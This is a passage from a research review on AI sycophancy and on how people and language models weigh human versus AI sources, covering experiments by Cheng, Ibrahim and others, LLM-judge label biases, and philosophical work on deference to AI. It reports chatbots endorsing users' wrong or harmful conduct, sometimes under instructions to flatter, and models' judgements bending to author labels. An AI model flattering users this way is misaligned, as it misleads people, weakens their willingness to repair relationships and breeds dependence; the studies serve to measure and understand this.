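In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They gave the models ordinary requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

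| Material | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by AI models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | about 87% |
| 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts | – | 47% |

The paper gives the gap in the first row as 48 per cent. This appears to mean percentage points, which would put the AI figure at about 87 per cent. The headline result, that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did, also seems to be a gap in percentage points, because 49 is about the average of the three gaps (48, 51 and 47). The second row contains a zero because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had judged against the writer.

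Maier and colleagues object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. In an earlier preprint of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the human answers as a mixture of the most popular Reddit replies and answers from professional advice columnists. Neither Reddit users nor columnists have to face the person asking, and blunt replies may be more entertaining to read. Cheng and colleagues checked the forum's verdicts against the judgements of paid online workers and got similar results, but those workers were not talking to the person asking either.

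The live chats about charity donations provide a better comparison, since the human and AI advisers had similar instructions and talked directly to the person deciding. In these chats, 87 per cent of the AI advisers affirmed what the person wanted to do, explicitly or implicitly, compared with 47 per cent of the human ones. None of the AI advisers challenged the person outright, and only 3 per cent of the human advisers did. The gap of 40 points is not much smaller than the one Cheng and colleagues found for ordinary advice, so Reddit users' taste for argument cannot explain most of what they found. The gap also appeared with ChatGPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, which was among those Cheng and colleagues tested.

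The chats don't show that all this agreement was unwarranted, because almost any donation is defensible. The human advisers were also strangers, and some thought they were advising a machine, which would have given them less reason to be kind. A friend might affirm people more often than these advisers did.

### What flattery does to judgement and trust

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people, though the preprint includes only two of them, with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering replies made people surer that they had been in the right, by 2.04 points out of 7 in the imagined dilemmas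 and 1.04 in the real conflicts. They also made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively.

People trusted the flattering AI more. They rated its competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher than the critical AI's, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

These figures compare flattery with criticism, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from each. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some people who felt vindicated may have been in the right. But the flattering chatbot had instructions to take their side whatever they had done, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

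In the remaining experiment, the researchers told each of 801 people that the replies came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written all of them. People who were told the replies were human trusted the source more, rated the replies higher and were more willing to return for advice. But the label had no significant effect on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to make amends, and flattery influenced them about equally under both labels. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference, but the result agrees with what Gallegos and colleagues found for political messages.

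### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of repeated flattery by assigning 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral chatbot gave several perspectives without taking a side, which avoided the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

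People normally prefer to ask friends and family for personal advice. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one (d = 0.19). The flattering chatbot's users also said they were more likely to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

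They did not become more certain of their views than people with the neutral chatbot. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 per cent of the shift towards asking AI, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent, and being in a good mood for 34 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the three overlap. They are only suggestive evidence about causes, because the researchers could not assign feelings at random.

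A further experiment supports the same explanation. After 500 people had brief conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. They were more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that theirs had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was objective. These answers suggest that many people know they are choosing comfort.

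The researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter people in this study, as in the live conflicts. The results show what flattery does but don't measure how much of it people get from the chatbots they use now.

### Warnings about flattery

Some American state legislators have proposed warnings on chatbots, partly to protect children. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such warnings with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a third saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the third group's warning and a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

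The plain AI label had no measurable effect. The two warnings about flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.18 and −0.16), their trust in its competence, and their view of its objectivity (all −0.11). But the warnings did not significantly change how right people felt they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair it.

The title is a little too confident. The warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09, almost as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's competence, although only the drop in trust was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and the true reduction could plausibly be as large as 0.20. Even that would undo only about a third of the effect in the earlier live-chat experiment, where flattery raised people's sense of being right by roughly 0.6 on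 the same scale compared with criticism.

The researchers suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery influences them by making them feel understood. People given the warnings did feel just as understood as the others. Participants in the 1997 experiment also knew that the computer's praise was meaningless, and it still affected them.

### How agreement passes for reliability

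Flattery can also earn trust when people are thinking sensibly about accuracy. Suppose someone is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and consults a source that is right on 90 per cent, with mistakes independent of hers. They will both be right on 63 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 3 per cent, so they will agree on 66 per cent. A source that guesses will agree with her only half the time. If she never learns the correct answers, she can reasonably take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

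A chatbot that always repeats her opinion breaks this rule, because it always agrees with her but is right only 70 per cent of the time, as often as she is. If she judges by agreement, she will trust it more than the better source. She will also miss what she could have learned from the better source, which is right about four times in five on the 34 per cent of questions where they disagree. With feedback, she would soon notice that one source is right more often than the other. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also needed feedback to tell a reliable chatbot from an unreliable one.

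People rarely get such feedback on personal advice. A friend who never gets an apology may call less often, and the person who followed the chatbot's advice may never connect the missed calls to that advice.

Several findings fit this account. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery influenced people more if they thought the adviser objective. In the mock interviews, Aharoni and Fridlund found that students told they had got the job rated the interviewer's expertise higher, whether they thought it was a person or a computer. In the donation chats, people who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative, and the correlation was almost the same for AI advisers (−0.41) as for human ones (−0.40).

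People therefore seem to make this mistake with both human and AI advisers, but they have more chances to make it with AI because AI agrees with them more often. This may partly explain the AI's large lead in trustworthiness over the human advisers in the donation experiment. But misplaced confidence in the AI's accuracy is probably not the only reason people return to it, since the three-week study found that feeling understood mattered and certainty did not. A direct test would be to tell some users how often a flattering adviser had been right, and compare their trust in it with that of users who weren't told.

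## 2025 and 2026: how language models judge human and AI sources

Language models often determine which claims people see. They summarise search results, recommend products, grade essays and screen job applications. A patient who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen may get a summary of two web pages, one by a pharmacist and one by an AI. If the model gives one page more weight, the patient's own opinion of AI sources hardly matters, because she sees only the summary.

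Researchers have therefore begun to repeat the experiments on algorithm aversion and source labels with language models instead of people. In these studies, a "preference" means only that a model's output favours one source when everything else is equal, not that the model has attitudes.

### Ratings and bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), Bo, Mok and Anderson repeated two classic experiments in mid-2024 with eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In one, a survey by Castelo and colleagues, the models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. The human was always a specialist, such as a pilot or a radio DJ.

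All eight models rated the human experts higher than the algorithms, by between 5 and 31 points on average. Five did so on every task, while people in the original survey had favoured humans on 77 per cent of tasks. The gap shrank when the researchers described an "expert algorithm" instead of a plain one, so part of the gap came from comparing a specialist with an unspecified program. The gap grew when they described an "LLM agent".

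The other experiment adapted the bet that Dietvorst and colleagues offered people in 2015. It gave a model ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes, then asked it to bet an imaginary $100 on either the expert or the algorithm for the next case. One predictor was 90 per cent accurate and the other 50 per cent. The six tasks included diagnosing heart disease and predicting students' results, reoffending and romantic matches.

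The human and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, so a perfect judge would have bet on each equally often. The models bet on the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time in trials about students and in trials about reoffending. They favoured the algorithm least in trials about heart disease, where they chose it 53 per cent of the time, chose the cardiologist 35 per cent of the time, and made no clear choice in the rest.

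When the human was the better predictor, the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about 68 per cent of the time. For the larger models, the figure was about 26 per cent. Bo and colleagues ran the experiment again in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regressions imply these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| | Human is better | Algorithm is better |
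|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The labels "human" and "algorithm" seem to have caused the bias, because the 2024 models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were called algorithms. A model that cannot tell from ten examples which predictor is better may rely on the label instead. That would explain why the bias shrank as models improved at the task. In the 2026 results, the remaining bias towards algorithms is just short of statistical significance.

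Bo and colleagues describe the 2024 results as a conflict between stated and revealed preferences, economists' terms for what people say they would choose and what they do choose. The distinction is weaker for language models, which had no more at stake in the imaginary bet than in the rating. The tests also gave the models different information, since only the bet included a track record. The models may have responded differently because the prompts were different.

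The models' stated preference has since changed direction. In 2026 the average ratings of experts and algorithms were about equal, but all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance would predict. The researchers suggest that the newer training data may reflect warmer public attitudes to AI, or that the models may reason differently, but they tested neither explanation.

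### Answers attributed to experts

A job title suggests that a source is accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a track record. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested how much a title alone can influence a model. They gave four models (Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1) 900 yes-or-no questions, divided equally between reading comprehension, reasoning from general knowledge, and moral judgement. A sentence in the prompt reported that nine domain experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half of the time, whatever the source.

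| Questions | Models' errors with no advice | Followed nine wrong "experts" | Followed nine wrong "LLMs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Allowing for questions they would have got wrong anyway, the models changed few answers on the reading and reasoning questions in response to nine other language models, but roughly a quarter to a third in response to nine experts.

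Friends had about as little influence as other language models, so the models were not favouring humans in general. In a second experiment, the models were shown opposite answers from one human and one language model. When a model changed its original answer in response, it sided with a human expert in 81 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the type of question, but with a friend in only 28 to 40 per cent. These models ranked an expert above an AI and an AI above a friend, the same order that could reconcile Önkal's results with Logg's. But Bajaj and Tiganj did not include an AI with expert credentials, so it is unclear how much of the experts' advantage came from being human.

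The models may have been right to follow the experts. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer and hears that an expert, who is also right 90 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes, disagrees. The odds are then even. If nine such experts all gave the same opposing answer, the model's answer would almost certainly be wrong. A model that believed the prompt should therefore have followed the experts much more often than these models did. Following such claims is risky, though, because anyone can write "nine experts agree" on a web page, and a model that reads the page may have no way to check.

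### Labels on whole texts

A model judging a whole text can assess the writing as well as the label, and Nahar's study of logical fallacies suggests that the label then matters little. People in the study were more lenient towards bad arguments labelled as human. But when Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found no significant difference in the models' judgements between any two labels.

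The models ignored the label, but they distinguished sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. On the five-point scale, Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 rated them 0.70 points higher, and Claude 0.66. The difference for people who saw no label was about 1.4 points.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found the opposite for literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one dull story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. For 30 of these styles, 556 people and 13 models chose between an English translation of Queneau's version and one by GPT-4. This is how often they chose GPT-4's:

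| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. All 13 models showed a larger effect than the human average. Queneau's fame cannot explain this, because the models responded similarly to the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". In a further study, 14 models judged passages written by one another and by GPT-4, and swapping the labels changed their choices by 25.8 percentage points.

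The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. With correct labels, they chose GPT-4's Cockney version 23 per cent of the time, and one model dismissed it as standard English with some slang. With the labels swapped, they chose it 90 per cent of the time, and the same model called it more natural. The models gave these reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show what caused the choice.

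The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Nahar's models rated one comment at a time, while the models in the style experiment had to choose between two passages. If a model would score two passages 3.5 and 3.4, a human label that adds 0.2 points to the second hardly changes its rating but reverses the choice. Seeing both labels together may also draw attention to them, as it seems to have done for readers of Airbnb profiles.

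Style is also more a matter of taste than logic is, although labels influenced the models even when there was a clear rule to check. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose that attempt 29 per cent of the time when it was labelled as AI and 64 per cent when it was labelled as human. They may not have noticed the mistakes, since language models are poor at spelling tasks. Each figure is based on fewer than 40 judgements.

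Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also collected separate ratings and found that most label effects were small. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, each shown once with no source and once under each of nine source labels. Averaged over all topics, attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered the ratings of the most affected model, DeepSeek Reasoner, by about six percentage points compared with no label.

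On politically sensitive subjects the effect could be much larger. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0 per cent when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that someone from China should support the Chinese government's position. An experiment that uses only the labels "human" and "AI" would not detect this effect of nationality.

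Newer models still respond to some labels. All ten models tested in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated a text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another's. Three of Germani and Spitale's four models had rated a statement lower when told they had written it, so the direction of this effect is not stable either.

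### Texts with no label

Most of what a model reads isn't labelled as written by a person or an AI, but the style may still influence which text the model prefers. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two unlabelled descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models chose GPT-4's description 89 per cent of the time for products, 78 per cent for papers and 70 per cent for films. Human judges chose it 36, 61 and 58 per cent of the time.

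Laurito and colleagues treat the human choices as a rough measure of how good the descriptions were, and the models' extra preference as bias. They warn that people who can't afford AI writing tools could be disadvantaged when a model decides whose work gets noticed. But the human baseline came from only 13 research assistants. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries, models and people chose the AI's versions almost equally often (56 and 57 per cent).

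It is also unclear what the models were responding to. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that because the texts were unlabelled, the result may not depend on recognising an AI author. A reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, supports part of this objection. It compared how often each model chose its own descriptions with how often it chose those of the other four models. After allowing for how popular each writer was and how much each judge favoured AI text in general, models favoured their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The true advantage is unlikely to be above about 4 points.

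All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them at least 77 per cent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and has a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses Laurito's public data. Wataoka and colleagues, whom Żatuchin cites, found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. This could explain the shared preference if one language model's text is easy for another to predict.

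### Different cues, different results

A language model can prefer text labelled as human and also prefer AI prose. People showed both preferences when they judged medical answers in the study by Ruben and colleagues. A shopping assistant that reads unlabelled listings has only style to distinguish human from AI descriptions, so it may choose a polished AI one. Author labels could shift its preference toward human-written listings. The choice also depends on the human writer, since GPT-4 had no advantage over Queneau when the models saw no labels.

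A track record can outweigh both label and style if the model can interpret it, and the 2026 betting results suggest that newer models usually can. None of these studies varied label, style and record together. Doing so would show, for example, whether a model still favours a human expert after seeing that an AI has been right more often.

Most of the figures also describe models that their makers have since replaced, including the eight in the 2024 betting experiment, the five that chose products and those that judged Queneau. GPT-5 and the models in the fallacy study are more recent, but they have successors too. Since the stated preference for human experts disappeared within about 18 months, the older results are a poor guide to what current models do.

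If newer models still share a taste for the same style, asking several of them to judge the same text would protect against errors less than it seems to. They would tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

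## Whether AI and human sources deserve different treatment: the philosophical debate since 2001

Treating an AI differently from a person is a mistake only if nothing justifies the difference. Experiments can show that people rate a text lower because it is labelled as AI-written, but not whether they are right to do so. Long before chatbots, philosophers studied a version of this problem by asking how someone who knows little about a subject can choose sensibly between experts.

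In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other on a question she can't judge herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman answers that a layperson may lack the experts' reasons but still have her own reasons for thinking that one of them is more likely to be right. He lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other ratings of their competence, signs of bias, and track records.

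It is harder to judge a chatbot than a person by how it argues. Goldman suggests that a layperson who can't follow a debate can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other never manages to. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of knowledge, which practised debaters and coached witnesses can fake. Such replies are close to worthless as a sign of a chatbot's knowledge, because chatbots are just as fluent when they are wrong.

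Credentials are harder to interpret. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, since established experts award it to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics. An AI can pass a medical examination, but a person who passes one has usually also spent years with patients, so her mark is evidence of abilities that the examination doesn't test. The same mark is weaker evidence of those abilities in an AI.

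Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a layperson to get. Goldman cites a 1999 review of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot earns no commission and has no career to protect, but its maker's commercial interests may bias its answers, and so may a tendency to flatter users.

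Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a layperson's best evidence of all. He points out that laypeople can later check many answers they couldn't judge when the expert gave them. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, though anyone there will be able to check on that day. AI has an advantage here, because researchers can put thousands of questions with known answers to a chatbot, while hardly any patient knows how often her own doctor is right. But the record has to fit the case. A chatbot's score on exam questions may not predict how well it answers a worried patient's rambling question, and the company may have replaced the model since the test.

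That leaves agreement from others, which raises the most serious problem for AI and comes last below.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces her other reasons instead of being added to them. Zagzebski adapted the idea, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. For example, when a driver who is late stops at a red light because the law requires it, she still has a reason to hurry, but she doesn't weigh it against the law.

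On Zagzebski's view, a person may treat a source as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she will do better by believing it than by working things out herself. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, defines conscientiousness as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth. The condition is not limited to human sources, and according to Anne Baril's review, *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities.

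The main argument for preemption is about accuracy. Suppose a person consults a source that is right more often than she is, but overrules it whenever her own view seems strong enough. She is as accurate as the source when she follows it but, Raz argues, only as accurate as she would be without it when she overrules it. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75 per cent of the time and a red one the rest. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to bet on green only 75 per cent of the time, so they are right in 62.5 per cent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

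In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) replies that this shows at most that people should follow a better source, and that they could do so by giving its claims enough weight to outweigh their other evidence every time. They would then do as well as the rats without setting any of their own evidence aside. They could do even better by following the source except when they are certain it is wrong.

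A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and a patient on 70 per cent, but the patient is right 99 per cent of the time on a few questions, perhaps about her own medical history. If their errors are independent and they disagree on one of these questions, the odds are 11 to 1 that the patient is right (0.99 × 0.1 against 0.01 × 0.9). Raz's argument assumes that the patient cannot identify such questions. They are exceptions like Meehl's broken leg, and the same caution about spotting exceptions applies.

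Lackey also asks how anyone could recognise an outrageous claim from an authority. Zagzebski discusses a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what she already knows, and Lackey points out that this is weighing. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. And someone who later loses faith in her authority will have collected hardly any other evidence.

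Lackey's alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest, as jurors do with expert witnesses.

The formula for the best weight on advice is part of this approach. It sometimes gives the advice a weight of 1, in which case weighing and preemption lead to the same belief.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI and sides with weighing. Lange argues that users should defer to a reliable AI unless the question lies outside the area where it has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user knows something that the AI probably didn't take into account. The last exception covers the patient who forgot to mention her kidney disease when she asked about ibuprofen.

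All four exceptions apply just as well to a doctor. Lange thinks deference to AI is nevertheless riskier, partly because AI systems show no hesitation and give no accessible reasons. But chatbots can now show hesitation and give accessible reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

### Whether a machine can testify

Philosophers call it testimony when someone tells another person something and expects to be believed. Many hold that only people can testify, which would make a doctor's word different in principle from a chatbot's.

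Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, defend this view with an argument from the philosopher Robert Brandom. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, by being ready to give reasons for it, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire and carries on playing hasn't really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't bear responsibility and so can't assert anything. They conclude that a machine's output justifies a belief only if a person vouches for it. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, similarly argues that a language model can't be an authority if nobody can hold it accountable.

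Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, take a middle position. They discuss Sanford Goldberg's objection that the makers of a thermometer may vouch for it in general, but nobody vouches for today's reading. A person who says that the clinic is open, by contrast, vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller answer with an example in which a policeman sends a boy to ask how the policeman's wife is. The question passes through two neighbours, and the reply comes back the same way. The boy vouches only for passing the message on correctly, but the policeman still learns from him that his wife is fine.

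Intention doesn't clearly separate people from machines either. Some philosophers think that a speaker must at least be capable of insincerity, but a company can program its telephone line to tell callers they are third in the queue when they aren't. Freiman and Miller therefore proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for a machine's words that were designed to resemble human testimony and that meet similar standards. They listed four remaining differences from people: machines couldn't be playful, kept to scripts, made different kinds of mistakes and had no moral worth. Chatbots can now be playful and speak without a script, and Freiman and Miller had said that such advances would require a rethink. Freiman (2024) later proposed "AI-testimony" for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that seem to the listener like a person's.

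Others set testimony aside and ask whether a machine can be an authority. According to Lange, Rico Hauswald holds that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so a source may not need beliefs or intentions. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine disagree in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, and that the real expert is the combination of an AI and a person who has learned to use it well.

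These disputes have less effect than one might expect on how much a person should believe a claim. If a doctor and a chatbot are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions like a patient's, and the patient knows nothing else that bears on the answer, she should be 90 per cent sure of what either one tells her. Sparrow and Flenady come close to accepting this. They compare AI to a parrot that reliably squawks "red" at red things, and accept that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. They also allow that a trustworthy person may be able to vouch for a machine just from observing it over time.

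Understanding matters in a similar way, because a source that understands a subject should answer unfamiliar questions better. A lack of understanding is therefore a reason to doubt an untested source. If tests include unfamiliar questions, their results already reflect whatever understanding contributes.

Responsibility affects what people may do with a claim. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, solely on the word of a competent colleague who gave her no details. She knows the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks that because she can't answer the patient's questions, she shouldn't flatly assert it. A doctor who repeats an AI's diagnosis without being able to defend it makes the same mistake.

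### Transparency

Many critics say people shouldn't rely on AI systems whose workings nobody can explain. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that this demand holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. A judge can't describe what happened in her brain when she refused bail. She gives reasons, such as the defendant's record, and Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for an algorithm.

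The false memories of the airline pilots in the simulator support the claim that people are opaque. But that doesn't make opacity harmless, and it could equally be a reason to ask more of people.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. To see why they could be right, suppose a program that detects skin cancer in photographs cites the irregular borders of moles in its explanations, but actually responds to the ruler that doctors tend to place beside a mole that worries them. Listeners know roughly how people see and think, so they can infer that a dermatologist who talks about borders is very unlikely to be relying on the ruler. They have no such background knowledge about the program, so they learn less from the same explanation.

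But someone could also discover the fault without understanding the program's inner workings, by testing it on photographs without rulers. The case therefore supports stricter scrutiny of machines more than it supports a demand for complete explanations. Scrutiny of a program is also worth more because one fault can affect every hospital that uses it, which makes scrutiny a task for manufacturers and regulators. An explanation benefits a patient only if it helps her notice mistakes, and not if it makes a wrong answer more convincing.

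### Reasons for less deference and reasons for more checking

A reason for treating AI and human sources unequally can justify giving a claim less weight or looking for other evidence before acting on it, and it can justify one without the other. Freiman and Miller mention a man whose credit card company charged him $81 billion for a tank of petrol, a mistake that no human cashier would make. Suppose a person and a machine each make five mistakes in 100 answers. The person's mistakes cost $10 each, while four of the machine's cost $10 each and the fifth costs $500. Both deserve the same confidence, but the expected loss per 100 answers is $50 for the person and $540 for the machine, so checking the machine's answers is worth nearly 11 times as much as checking the person's.

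Unfamiliar patterns of error justify more checking even when two sources are equally accurate. People know some of the warning signs in other people, such as a doctor who is tired or speaking outside her specialty, but they may miss the equivalent signs in a machine. The same is true of a person from an unfamiliar profession, though, and a frequent user can learn where a particular chatbot tends to fail.

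Incentives and liability are a weaker reason to defer less to AI than they seem. The risk of losing her licence for careless advice probably makes a doctor more careful. But if the patient knows how accurate doctors and chatbots are on such questions, the figure for doctors already reflects that care, and counting it again would be a mistake. If liability lets the patient claim compensation, it can be a good reason to consult a doctor about a dangerous decision, but it is not a reason to think the chatbot wrong. Liability doesn't always favour people, since a stranger on a forum is no more accountable than a chatbot. The law may also find ways to assign responsibility for what machines do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts have long inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes, without claiming to describe anyone's actual state of mind.

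AI now often has an advantage over human advisers in answering questions. Lackey values advisers who explain clearly, listen patiently and respond to a person's concerns, and she suggests that laypeople can recognise these qualities even when they can't tell who is right. A chatbot can do all of this at any hour, but a flattering chatbot shows the same qualities. Patience and clarity alone are therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is accurate, and they are not very good evidence that a doctor is. Asking questions is useful when the answers contain something a patient can check, such as the name of a drug interaction.

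The best reason to defer less to AI is that its track record is unknown, which can make it reasonable to trust a text less when it is labelled as AI-written. A reader who can't judge a text has to estimate its accuracy from its source. If doctors are right on 90 per cent of such questions and chatbots on 80 per cent, she should believe the same sentence less when it comes from a chatbot. The reverse holds if chatbots are more accurate. People already treat doctors and neighbours this way. Once she knows how accurate this particular source is on questions like hers, the label should stop mattering. An unknown track record therefore doesn't justify marking down an AI that readers know to be the better forecaster, as many of Dietvorst's participants did.

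### When many sources share one error

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence is agreement, and he shows that agreement among many people can be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a listener who already knows his opinion should not change her mind at all when she learns that 1,000 followers share it.

Goldman uses conditional probabilities to show that a second source's agreement supports a claim only if that source is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim, and a source that is right 90 per cent of the time endorses it. The odds become 9 to 1. If a second source with the same accuracy agrees independently, they become 81 to 1. A dependent source multiplies the odds by the chance that it would repeat a true claim divided by the chance that it would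 repeat a false one. For a follower who repeats everything a guru says, that ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who repeats only 80 per cent of the guru's claims, if he is just as likely to repeat the false ones as the true ones. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says is a non-discriminating reflector of the user.

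People who consult a chatbot usually fall somewhere in between. In their first conversation with a chatbot, Jones's students accepted 84 per cent of the true answers they had disagreed with and 57 per cent of the false ones. If a friend responds to a chatbot in the same way, her agreement multiplies the odds that its answer is true by 84 ÷ 57, or about 1.5. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1, whereas an independent source would raise them to 81 to 1.

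The same problem affects numerical estimates. If n advisers each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

If five advisers each have a typical error of 10, the average of their estimates is typically off by about 4.5 when their errors are independent and about 9.2 when their errors correlate at 0.8. The correlated group is only about as accurate as 1.2 independent advisers, so five people who all asked the same chatbot may provide little more evidence than one person. Even an unlimited number of advisers with that correlation would leave an error of about 8.9, which is more than the 7.1 expected from two independent advisers.

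The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. People word their questions differently and may get different answers, and some check the answers. If the chatbot flatters people, the answers may also differ because it repeats each person's own opinion, which doesn't make them more informative.

Human sources share errors too. Goldman notes that experts in one field often influence each other or learn from the same people, and that a bias can affect a whole discipline. Agreement among five doctors who trained with the same outdated textbook is weaker evidence than agreement among five who trained independently. The difference is one of scale, since a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to people who have never met and have no teacher or textbook in common.

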